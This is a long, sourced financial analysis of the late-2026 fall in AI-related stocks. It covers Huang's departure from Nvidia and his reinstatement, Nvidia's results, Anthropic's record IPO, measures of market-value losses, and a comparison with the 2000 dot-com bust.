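Nvidia's size is the simplest link between Huang and the indexes. The Nasdaq composite weights companies by market value, so a company's effect on the index is its weight multiplied by its percentage change. 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026) put the Nasdaq's loss for November at 2.7%, or about $1.3 trillion, which implies a total value of about $48 trillion at the end of October. On 11 November, the index was at almost the same level and Nvidia was worth about $4.2 trillion, or roughly 9% of the total.

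Nvidia makes up 9% of the Nasdaq, so a 14% fall in its shares takes about 1.3% off the index even if no other share moves. Nvidia closed down 4.34% on the 12th, which took 0.39% off the Nasdaq. This matches the index's whole loss, so its other companies were flat on average. Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 is smaller because that index also includes many large companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

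Huang's departure could also change what investors expected Nvidia to earn. Musk said that many of its supply deals rested on verbal agreements with Huang, as 梁 (2026) reported in *黄仁勋杀回来了，英伟达却回不去了*. Nvidia had made future supply commitments of $518 billion and given guarantees of up to $118 billion on behalf of others. If suppliers or customers trusted Huang more than the company, they might ask a successor for better terms. But Musk was lobbying for Huang's return, and his argument applies mainly to deals that Nvidia had yet to put in writing, because signed contracts bind the company whoever runs it.

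Relations with Washington were probably a bigger worry. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but chips sold legally to a data-center company elsewhere in Asia can end up with Chinese users. The Megaspeed allegations drew attention to this kind of customer. According to 梁, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded that Nvidia explain within ten days how its chips had reached China in breach of the rules, and that it look outside the company for a new chief executive. Officials who distrusted Nvidia's checks on its customers could punish the company, require licenses for more countries or tighten the limits on China.

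New rules of that kind would normally apply to AMD too. AMD's shares rose nearly 6% on the day Huang resigned, so investors seem to have feared trouble specific to Nvidia more than stricter limits on the whole industry.

### The return

On Monday 23 November, 11 days after announcing Huang's resignation, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director. 中财网's report of 1 December correctly states that he soon got his job back, but it describes the affair as a private matter and leaves out the questions about national security and chip exports.

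Less than a week before Huang's return, on Nvidia's 17 November earnings call, Jones said that the directors had unanimously accepted his resignation and did not intend to bring him back, because his personal conduct had broken the company's code, according to 凤凰网's *辞任11天后 黄仁勋恢复英伟达总裁、CEO及董事职务* (2026). The board had already hired a search firm. One possible successor, Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm, extended his contract there to 2033 on the day Huang returned.

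By the 23rd, the directors had met with Huang several times and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". They had also heard from senior US officials and concluded that his return posed no national security risk. The announcement did not mention the code of conduct, so it remains unclear why a breach that barred Huang on Tuesday no longer did the following Monday.

Outside pressure probably contributed to Huang's reinstatement. Shareholders such as the investment firms Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management had publicly urged the board to consider taking him back. On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote that reinstating Huang would be "the best thing for the company", as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The next day he added that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump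 still wanted Nvidia to finish examining its compliance with export controls.

Huang returned under closer supervision. Jones stayed on as chair, and the independent directors will complete their investigation. A new committee, made up only of independent directors, oversees national security and export controls. Nvidia is recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee instead of to Huang. 梁 contrasts these terms with the return of Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023. Altman was back in less than a week, and several of the directors who had removed him left.

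### How much of the fall came from the affair

Nvidia's shares jumped 31.48% on the day Huang returned, lifting the company's value from about $3 trillion to almost $4 trillion. The jump recovered 82.68% of their losses since 11 November. The share price, as calculated from these percentages, rose from about $126 before the announcement to about $165 at the close, almost exactly where it had stood on the evening of the resignation.

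| Date | News about Huang | Nvidia | Nasdaq composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 November | First sessions after the board opened its investigation | down more than 9% | +2.0% |
| 12 November | Resignation | −4.3% | −0.4% |
| 23 November | Return | +31.5% | +6.5% |

To estimate what a piece of news did to a share, analysts often subtract the move that the wider market would have led them to expect:

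$$A = R_N - \beta R_M$$

Here $R_N$ is Nvidia's return, $R_M$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ is how many percentage points Nvidia usually moves when the market moves one point. In the week to 13 November, Nvidia lost 12.75% while the S&P 500 gained 2.5%. If $\beta$ is 1, the loss not explained by the market is about 15%, or $690 billion of the $4.5 trillion Nvidia was worth before the week began. If $\beta$ is 2, which may be more realistic for a volatile chip stock, it is nearly 18%, or $800 billion. There was no other major bad news about Nvidia that week, so the affair probably caused most of this loss. Some investors may also have moved money to AMD because Oppenheimer upgraded it on Monday, or sold Nvidia shares before its results.

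Huang's return gives a second estimate. Nvidia rose about 25 percentage points more than the Nasdaq on 23 November, a gain of roughly $760 billion. This is close to the first estimate, partly by luck. Huang's return came together with Trump's assurance about national security, so the gain also includes relief that the government would not act against Nvidia. But some of the Nasdaq's rise came from the same news, and subtracting it makes the estimate too low. 梁 treats the jump of about $1 trillion as the value investors put on Huang himself, which is probably too high because the jump includes that relief.

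The effect on other companies had grown by the time Huang returned. Nvidia made up about 7% of the Nasdaq before its jump, so it contributed a little over two percentage points of the index's 6.5-point gain. The rest came from other shares, which had barely reacted when Huang resigned. They had fallen hard in the week before his return, and some of them would probably have recovered anyway.

Even with Huang back, Nvidia's shares ended November down 24.5% for the month, and the company was worth nearly $2 trillion less than at its peak. About $1.2 trillion of that loss came before the board opened its investigation.

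## Nvidia's results, Anthropic's IPO and the slide of late November

In the week after Huang resigned, investors with doubts about AI got new evidence from two companies. Nvidia published quarterly results on Tuesday 17 November that beat its forecasts, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday the 19th in the largest IPO on record. But on Friday the Nasdaq composite fell 5.28% and lost the last of its gains for 2026.

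### Nvidia's record quarter

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56% of revenue. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue.

Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion, give or take 2%, and analysts had expected $109.15 billion, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*. Actual revenue was above the top of Nvidia's range and 6.1% above the analysts' estimate. Adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share, against an expected $2.47. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, while analysts expected roughly $125 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

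Before the report, option prices implied a move of 7% to 8.5% in either direction. At 4:25 p.m. Nvidia's shares were up 2.3% from their close of $155.46, but they closed nearly 3% lower on Wednesday, according to 梁. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed after Nvidia earnings, Fed minutes* (2026) attributed the fall to uncertainty over Huang's departure. The early rise probably came before the earnings call, on which Nvidia's chair ruled out bringing him back. AMD's shares rose on Wednesday, which also suggests that investors were more worried about Nvidia than about demand for chips.

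The forecast was also less impressive than it looked. Nvidia's next quarter has an extra week, and the company expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall to between 71% and 72%. The table uses the midpoint of that range.

| | Quarter to 25 October | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130 billion |
| Weeks in the quarter | 13 | 14 |
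| Revenue per week | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Gross profit per week | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion |

Under Nvidia's forecast, weekly revenue would grow by about 4%, after growing 20% in the quarter just reported, and weekly gross profit would not grow. Nvidia's forecasts can be cautious, though. If revenue beat this forecast by 7%, as it did the last one, weekly revenue would rise by almost 12%. The forecast also excluded sales of data-center computing products to China.

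Even before Wednesday's fall, Nvidia's share price suggested that investors had serious doubts about its future. The price of $155.46 was about 14.5 times annual adjusted earnings, assuming every quarter matched the latest one. That is low for a company whose sales had doubled in a year. Another good quarter could do little to ease those doubts. The quarter had also ended nine days before the election, so its sales could not show whether customers would build less afterwards.

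Interest rates gave investors another reason for caution that Wednesday. Minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting showed that almost all officials thought a further rise would probably be appropriate in December. Fed governor Christopher Waller said the central bank would probably need to raise rates by half a percentage point, twice the usual step, unless it clearly signaled another rise for January. The Dow fell 1.11%, while the Nasdaq gained 0.42%.

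### The largest IPO on record

Anthropic priced its IPO that evening. It had planned to sell shares for $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $64.4 billion at the top of the range. It sold them at $83 and raised $81.34 billion at a valuation of $1.414 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. The previous IPO record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

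Most of the increase came from selling more shares. The earlier figures imply a sale of about 826 million shares, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million. So investors were willing on Wednesday night to buy almost a fifth more stock than planned, at a price above the planned range, when AI shares were already well below their October highs.

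The first trade on Thursday was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The share count implied by the IPO valuation gives about $1.9 trillion, so Constantin's figure may include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The price reached $115 (Semblen, *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*) and fell below $100 within minutes (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). It closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price.

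On Friday the shares fell 8.5% to $88.91. Investors who had bought at Thursday's opening price had lost 20% in two days, while those who had received shares in the IPO were still up 7%. The Wall Street Journal called the IPO a "bust" in its headline that day, but the shares did not close below the offer price until Tuesday 24 November, when they ended at $81.90.

The sale was good news for much of the AI trade. It raised enough to pay about 18% of Anthropic's $441 billion in non-cancellable computing commitments, so its suppliers had less reason to worry about being paid. But the IPO also gave investors a daily price for a leading AI developer, and other AI shares could suffer when that price fell. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) describes in its headline the role that investors had given the stock. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called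 the debut a critical step in reassuring the market but "really just the beginning".

### Whether the IPO drew money from other shares

When investors buy existing shares, the sellers can put the cash into other shares, but in an IPO of new shares the cash goes to the company. Anthropic will spend its $81 billion on computing, staff and other costs, so little of it will return to the stock market soon. Buybacks move cash the other way, from companies to investors. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October, and Anthropic raised nearly three times as much in one sale.

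Buyers without spare cash have to sell something to pay for new shares, and shares in similar companies are the natural choice. A fund that limits AI to a fifth of its portfolio, and has reached that limit, can buy Anthropic only by selling other AI shares. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors. That comes to about $16 billion. Small investors who bought Anthropic could not spend the same money on Nvidia when its price fell, as many had done on the morning of Huang's resignation.

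An IPO can also push prices down by making investors expect more shares to be sold later. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina, and most of the rest would presumably follow. OpenAI plans its own IPO for 2027. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to warn that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

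Thursday's trading is the best evidence that the IPO drew money out of other shares. As Anthropic's shares began trading, the Dow fell 2.19%, the S&P 500 2.02% and the Nasdaq 2.25%, and Nvidia lost 3.3%. Technology shares usually fall much further than the Dow when investors worry about AI, so the similar losses suggest that investors were selling shares of all kinds, as they might to raise cash. But fear of higher interest rates could have produced the same pattern.

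Selling to raise cash for Anthropic's IPO explains Friday less well. IPO buyers normally pay one business day after trading starts, so payment was due on Friday 20 November. Sellers of other shares also receive their cash one business day after the sale. Investors who needed that cash for Anthropic would have sold by Thursday, because the proceeds of a Friday sale would not arrive until Monday.

The sum was also small compared with Friday's losses. Companies in the Nasdaq composite were worth about $45 trillion on Thursday evening, and Friday's 5.28% fall erased about $2.4 trillion, 29 times what Anthropic had raised. Modest sales can move prices a lot when other investors are reluctant to buy, but that reluctance would still need explaining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He will soon have shares to sell, and the claim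 is hard to believe given that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on the fourth day of trading. The IPO probably added to Thursday's selling, but it explains at most a small part of Friday's.

### Friday 20 November

Asian markets fell first. Taiwan's main index lost 5.65%, completing its steepest weekly drop since October 1997. The main indexes in Japan and South Korea each fell about 5%. Before New York opened, Reuters listed slower data-center expansion, higher borrowing costs and Huang's departure as worries.

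At 12:59 p.m. the newsletter editor Luke Lango wrote that money was "leaving tech, not the market", according to Lichtenberg. He added that the Dow was up at the time, as was an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500. If his figures were right, the selling spread quickly in the last three hours. The Dow closed down 1.93% and the S&P 500 down 3.70%, which put both in a correction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell. It was the index's seventh loss in a row, its longest losing streak since February 2020.

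*뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026) reported that the VIX volatility index rose 26% to 35.89, its highest close since April 2025. SanDisk fell 16.05% and Broadcom 12.19%. Most AI companies' shares fell nearly as much as they had on 5 November, but Nvidia's and CoreWeave's fell more.

| | 5 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite | −5.5% | −5.3% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −11.5% | −10.7% |
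| Micron | −17.5% | −13.9% |
| AMD | −17.3% | −13.3% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −14.0% |
| CoreWeave | −9.8% | −12.0% |

Nvidia's shares fell 14%, to about 48% below their 6 October record, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was examining the company's accounting. The reports were damaging because they cast doubt on the figures that had been the best argument for AI shares three days earlier, although an examination is not a finding of wrongdoing. Nvidia made up nearly 8% of the Nasdaq composite, so its fall directly took about 1.1 percentage points off the index. Other companies accounted for the remaining four-fifths of the index's decline.

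The reports could have hurt other chipmakers if investors thought Nvidia's sales overstated demand for AI equipment. AMD and Broadcom, which had risen on the day Huang resigned, both fell more than 12% on 20 November, so investors no longer saw trouble at Nvidia as good for its rivals.

Higher borrowing costs are also a plausible cause, but only for companies that lenders had begun to distrust. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.05% to 4.91% that day, which should have helped share prices. But SpaceX had to offer 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt, which meant paying about $2.7 billion a year in interest. That rate was nearly as high as the average junk-bond yield in mid-October, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion from shareholders only five months before. Lango concluded that lenders were closing the "capital spigot" for weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave and Nebius. This helps explain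 CoreWeave's 12% fall but not Micron's, since a memory maker with soaring profits needs to borrow much less.

President Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. Developers already faced bans and refused permits at home, so the tax would leave them fewer ways around local opposition. But it was only a threat, and hyperscalers would pay the tax, while chip and memory makers had the worst losses.

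The economic news was fairly good. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment rose to 51.5 from 48, and the inflation consumers expected over the next year fell to 3.7% from 4.7%. Walmart's shares rose a day after it raised its forecast.

Among the causes Reuters named, Huang's departure was eight days old and fears about data-center construction dated from the election. The SEC reports were new and serious, but they do not explain an industry-wide fall of this size. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, described "panic selling" by investors trying to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked. Hedge funds were also having their worst week since April 2025, which probably led some of them to sell. Investors who had already lost money six days in a row most likely took several pieces of bad news as a reason to sell.

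Others on Wall Street thought the selling had more to do with mood than with profits. Chris Larkin, head of trading at the broker E*Trade, called the move "highly sentiment driven" and said that only five of the past 15 corrections from record highs had turned into bear markets. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank called the market "very oversold", meaning it had fallen too far too quickly.

### Thanksgiving week

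The Nasdaq rebounded 6.5% on Monday 23 November, helped by Huang's return to Nvidia. It lost about 1.5% on Tuesday and was down another 3.79% by 11:28 a.m. on Wednesday, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026). At one point the Nasdaq-100 was 20% below its record close, on the edge of a bear market. Anthropic's IPO was meant to support other AI shares, but its own shares missed their rebound, falling nearly 8% over Monday and Tuesday while the Nasdaq rose almost 5%.

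Part of Wednesday's selling had little to do with AI. The United States had proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including 20% on goods from China on top of existing duties of roughly 25%. New figures also showed faster economic growth and higher inflation, which made interest-rate rises more likely. Tariffs and higher rates would affect AI companies, because data centers use a lot of imported hardware and borrowed money, but they would also affect many other businesses.

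AI shares still fell much further than the rest of the market. Late that morning the S&P 500's technology sector was down 5.2%, Nvidia 8.7% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index 7.3%, while the Dow had lost 1.21%. Amazon was down 5.4% and Alphabet 5%. Investors had bought both the day after the election, but now they were selling data center builders as well as their suppliers.

Good results did not protect AI shares that week either. Dell, which makes AI servers, raised its forecasts for annual revenue and profit, but its shares fell 7%. HP, which mainly sells personal computers and printers, also beat expectations, and its shares rose 11.7%. Chris Brigati, chief investment officer at the investment firm SWBC, said there was "little incentive for a rebound" without evidence that AI spending would deliver the expected revenue and profit.

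The S&P 500 rebounded within days anyway, from 7,020 on Wednesday morning back to roughly 7,300 or higher after Thursday's Thanksgiving holiday and a short session on Friday 27 November. That level follows from Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), which reported a week later that a 1.5% fall had wiped out the index's gain for the week.

The Nasdaq ended November down 2.7%, its worst November since 2008. It closed at about 24,750, up 8% from the morning of the 25th, less than three trading days earlier. Expectations for what AI will earn over the next decade seldom change that quickly, so such large swings in both directions more likely came from investors cutting their holdings in fear and then buying back.

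### The first days of December

The recovery lasted until Thursday 3 December, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,405.98. On Friday the Nasdaq fell 2.37% and the S&P 500 1.47%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

Nvidia fell 7.81% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its full quarterly report with the SEC. Companies announce their headline results first and submit the detailed filing after an outside auditor has reviewed the accounts. A delay doesn't mean that the figures published on 17 November were wrong. But the timing was awkward, as the news came two weeks after the first reports of the SEC's examination and a day after senators had questioned Huang about chips that ended up in China, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh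 AI worries* (2026) noted.

The other bad news was that OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one session. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close. AMD closed down 8.02%, Broadcom 7.82% and Micron 4.47%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

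The selling stayed mostly within technology, unlike on 20 November. By mid-afternoon, more S&P 500 stocks had risen than fallen. The US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, against an expected gain of 85,000, and investors reduced their bets on interest-rate rises in 2027. The ten-year Treasury yield slipped from 5.08% to 5.02%, and shares in homebuilders rose. For AI companies, doubts about Nvidia's accounts and OpenAI's sales evidently outweighed the expected benefit of cheaper borrowing.

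The closing levels below come from Xinhua and The Korea Times. The levels for 17, 19 and 24 November and 3 December are calculated from the point changes reported in the next session.

| Index | 17 Nov | 18 Nov | 19 Nov | 20 Nov | 24 Nov | 3 Dec | 4 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,340.53 | 7,323.63 | 7,175.83 | 6,910.39 | 7,201.09 | 7,405.98 | 7,297.07 |
| Nasdaq composite | 24,328.38 | 24,429.89 | 23,879.20 | 22,617.73 | 23,733.53 | 24,773.02 | 24,186.78 |
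| Dow Jones | 50,759.42 | 50,198.17 | 49,097.06 | 48,147.33 | 50,018.70 | 51,156.87 | 50,760.79 |

On 4 December the Dow closed within two points of its level just before Nvidia's results, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were each about 0.6% below theirs. The Nasdaq was still about 12% below its October record but was up for the year again.

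## How much was lost, and how the fall compares with 2000

A widely used estimate that the selloff erased about $9 trillion has no sound source. It appeared on 21 November in Press TV's *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026). The headline and summary give no calculation, dates or starting peak, and refer only to "global stock markets". Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and had a reason to prefer a large number, because Iran was at war with the United States.

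Better-documented totals cover fewer shares and shorter periods. The figures below come from 梁, 李, Croucher and 中财网.

| Shares | Period | Loss of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 companies | October | more than $2 trillion |
| Nasdaq-100 companies | 5 November | $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion |
| All Nasdaq companies | Week to 20 November | more than $4 trillion |
| Nvidia | 5 November | $447 billion |
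| Nvidia | Peak to 30 November | nearly $2 trillion |

Adding these rows together would count some losses twice, because Nvidia belongs to both groups, and would ignore the rebound between the two worst weeks. Even a single day's loss can be hard to establish. Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026) gives $2.5 trillion as the loss for the whole US market on 5 November, the same sum that 梁 gives for the Nasdaq-100 alone. Shares outside the Nasdaq-100 also fell heavily that day, so the whole market must have lost more than the Nasdaq-100 did.

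The weekly figure allows a rough check of the $9 trillion. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, so if its companies lost more than $4 trillion, they had been worth at least $40 trillion. Scaling that value to the index's levels on 6 October and 20 November gives a loss of at least $7.9 trillion, and the same calculation from 中财网's dollar figure for November gives about $9.5 trillion. A $9 trillion loss is therefore believable for Nasdaq companies between the October peak and 20 November. It is probably too low for all the world's markets over the same weeks, though it could be about right for them in the final week alone.

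### What a loss of market value means

A company's market value changes by the number of its shares, $N$, multiplied by the change in their price:

$$\Delta V = N \times \Delta P$$

If a company has 10 billion shares and the price falls from $100 to $80, it loses $200 billion of market value. Very few of the shares need to change hands for this to happen. Suppose investors trade 50 million of them at $80, or 0.5% of the total. The buyers pay the sellers $4 billion. The owners of the other 9.95 billion shares neither pay nor receive anything, but their shares are now worth $80 each as well. Nobody has taken $200 billion out of the market, so nobody has that money to spend on other shares.

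Fairly small sales can lower prices across a whole market, as they did in Seoul on 20 November. *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (Lee, 2026) reports that foreign investors and institutions sold a net 2.08 trillion won (about $1.6 billion) of shares on the main exchange, and that small investors bought most of them. South Korea's Kospi index still fell 5.21%, because the prices in those trades also set the value of the shares that weren't sold.

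The losses matter even to investors who don't sell. Someone who has borrowed against shares may face a margin call, and a company that needs cash has to give up more ownership to get it. To raise $8 billion, the company in the example would have to issue 100 million shares at $80, instead of 80 million at $100. The loss also depends on when an investor bought. At $80, an owner who paid $40 has still doubled their money, while one who paid $100 has lost a fifth.

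### November's loss and the fall from the peak

A monthly change can hide most of a decline that began earlier. If a share goes from $100 to $80 in October and to $70 in November, it is down 12.5% for November but 30% from its peak. The two monthly losses multiply:

$$1 - (1-0.20)(1-0.125) = 0.30$$

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost more than 15% in October. It lost another 11.7% in November, according to 东方财富网's *美股三大指数集体收涨 英伟达11月累跌超25%* (2026). Over the two months, the index fell about 25%.

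The Nasdaq composite lost 3.77% in November, closing the month at 24,479.21 after ending October at 25,437.00. 每日经济新闻's *美股三大指数集体收涨 英伟达11月累跌超25%* (2026) gives the same percentage. 中财网 reports a loss of 2.7%, which the closing prices contradict.

The lower figure almost certainly comes from starting the count a day late. From the close on Monday 2 November, the month's first trading day, the Nasdaq lost 2.72%, the S&P 500 2.61% and the Dow 2.23%. These match 中财网's figures of 2.7%, 2.6% and 2.2%, so its figures leave out Monday's trading. The S&P 500 loss of "about 2.6 percent" in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) also leaves out Monday's trading. With Monday included, 中财网's $1.3 trillion loss for Nasdaq companies becomes about $1.8 trillion.

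The index fell only 3.77% in November, even though it fell more than 5% on each of two days. It was down 11.1% for the month at the close on 20 November, then regained 8.2% over the next five sessions.

The table shows changes in the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 from their record closes on 6 October, which were 27,599.79 for the Nasdaq and 7,818.93 for the S&P 500. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) gives both records. The October closing levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026).

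| | Change in November | Change from peak to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite | −3.8% | −11.3% |
| S&P 500 | −3.1% | −6.1% |
| Dow Jones | −1.8% | −5% or worse |
| Nvidia | worse than −25% | about −36% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | about −10.7% | −10.7% or worse |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | about −4.8% | −4.8% or worse |

Some of these entries are estimates. The Dow was in a correction when it closed at 48,147.33 on 20 November, so its high must have been about 53,500 or more. Nvidia's fall from its peak is calculated from its daily changes and market value. The monthly losses for South Korea and Japan come from 中财网 and may also start a day late. Each market's fall from its peak is at least as large as its loss for the month.

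The Nasdaq-100 ended November at 27,065.43, down from an October peak of 31,361, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). That is a fall of 13.7%, but the index was still up about 7.2% for the year. It had been up about 24% at its peak, so investors who had held it since January kept a little under a third of their peak gain.

A share needs a larger percentage gain to recover from a fall than the percentage it lost. After a 48% drop, it has to rise 92% to regain its old price. Nvidia was therefore still about a third below its record after jumping 31% on 23 November.

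### Losses outside the United States

Asian markets with many chip and memory companies fell the most. Tokyo and Seoul each lost about 6% in election week, according to AFP's *Tech Stocks Suffer Bloodbath as US Midterms Fuel AI Fears* (2026). In the week to 20 November the Kospi fell another 7.95%, and the South Korean government prepared its market stabilization fund and widened limits on share buybacks, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). The Kospi closed that week at 4,869.96, its lowest level since 20 January.

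The small investors who bought in Seoul that Friday soon faced further losses. On 25 November the Kospi fell 6.2% to 4,697.51 (Lai, 2026, *Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares tumble*). Samsung Electronics lost 9.9% and SK Hynix 11.1%. The Kospi had fallen more than 11% in eight sessions, while the US indexes had already begun to recover.

In Japan, companies that depend on a single customer or investment lost the most. SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, fell as much as 16.16% on 20 November, 李 reported, and another 14.8% on the 25th. The memory maker Kioxia also lost 14.2% that day, while the Nikkei fell only 2.8% and Taiwan's main index fell 5%. By then, emerging-market shares, which include South Korea's and Taiwan's in most indexes, had been approaching a bear market for several days.

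India's Sensex rose 2.4% on 25 November to a six-month high and nearly erased its loss for the year. India has few large listed makers of AI hardware, so its investors missed much of both the boom and the fall. China's Shanghai Composite, by contrast, slid 1.5% to its lowest level in more than a year, but the expected US tariffs explain that at least as well as AI does.

### Who gained

Within the United States, investors moved towards companies whose profits don't depend on data centers, a shift traders call rotation. Healthcare is the clearest case. On 6 October, when the AI trade peaked, healthcare was the only one of the S&P 500's eleven sectors to fall. On 2 December it rose 1.68% and led the market while the Nasdaq lost 0.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). That day the Dow, which holds fewer technology companies, completed its longest winning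 streak since May 2025.

Makers of consumer staples, such as food and household goods, rose 0.68% on 20 November, the worst day of late November, while the other ten sectors fell. When technology recovered on 30 November, staples fell 1.58%, more than any other sector. These moves are consistent with investors switching between AI and safer businesses, although Nike and Walmart also had bad days of their own on the 30th.

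Some companies rose because of their own results. AppLovin, an advertising-technology company, gained 30.2% during the morning of 5 November after reporting better profits than analysts had expected and approving a buyback of up to $3.6 billion, AP reported. Apple rose more than 2% in November, its fifth monthly gain in a row. It spends far less on data centers than the hyperscalers, so some investors may have seen it as a safer technology stock.

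The gains were too small to offset the losses of AI companies, which made up a large share of the indexes. On 6 October Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, global head of equities at UBS, had written that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed" and advised investors to diversify. Even a fund that held the whole S&P 500 had more than a third of its money in eight companies.

### Seven companies in 2000 and 2026

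The dot-com boom, in which investors paid very high prices for internet and network companies, ended in March 2000. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column of 22 November, compares seven technology companies that were listed both then and now. The 2000 figures run from each company's high to the end of that year, and the 2026 figures run from its high to the time of writing.

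| Company | Main business | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | Software, now also data centers | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | Network equipment | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | Chips for phones | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | Data storage | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | Graphics chips, now mostly for AI | −62% | −48% |

The average fall is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026, which supports Mackintosh's view that the two declines were remarkably alike. He argued that it would be hard to say from this list alone that one was a burst bubble and the other wasn't. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, almost 15% in 2000 and 12% in 2026. In both years, gains in other industries partly offset the losses. Utilities and consumer staples each rose more than 40% in 2000, and healthcare rose 24% between late April and late November 2026.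 The healthcare rise began more than five months before AI shares peaked, so investors moving out of AI can explain only part of it.

#### The choice of companies

The resemblance is much weaker for the market as a whole. The Nasdaq composite fell from 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to 2,470.52 at the end of that year, a loss of 51%. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026 it lost 18%. The seven companies fell about as much as the index in 2000, but nearly three times as much as the index in 2026.

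Part of the gap comes from measuring each company's fall from its own high and the index's fall from a single date, which normally makes the companies' average fall larger. But that was also true in 2000, when the gap was tiny.

The list also leaves out companies that went bankrupt or disappeared after 2000. Many dot-com companies lost nearly everything, so looking only at survivors makes that bust seem milder than it was. Alphabet, Meta and CoreWeave are missing because none of them was publicly traded in 2000. Microsoft and Amazon were, and they would have been natural additions because they pay for much of the AI build-out.

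Not all seven fell because of AI. Intel's worst day followed a warning about personal computers, and Qualcomm depends mainly on phones. Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips in 2000 and the world's most valuable company in 2026, so similar percentage falls had very different effects on the market. Seagate is also hard to compare across the two periods because, as Mackintosh notes, it merged and later became a separate company again.

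#### The different time spans

The S&P 500 peaked in March 2000, so that year's decline took place over about nine months. The 2026 decline had lasted less than seven weeks. A similar loss in about a sixth of the time could mean that the fall was more severe, or that fear led investors to sell within a few weeks what they would otherwise have sold over a much longer period.

Mackintosh also happened to measure the losses near a low, in a column published on the Sunday between the crash of 20 November and Nvidia's jump on the 23rd. By 30 November, Nvidia's loss had shrunk from 48% to about 36%, and the S&P 500 was 6.1% below its record close, roughly half the fall he reported. On those figures, the 2026 fall looks noticeably milder than the one in 2000.

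The rebound is weak evidence that the decline is over. The Nasdaq rose by about a third between late May and mid-July 2000 and then fell to new lows. An investor who bought at the end of 2000, after the losses in Mackintosh's table, lost another 55% by October 2002. If the two declines are alike, most of the losses from the 2026 selloff could still be ahead.

#### The recession that followed

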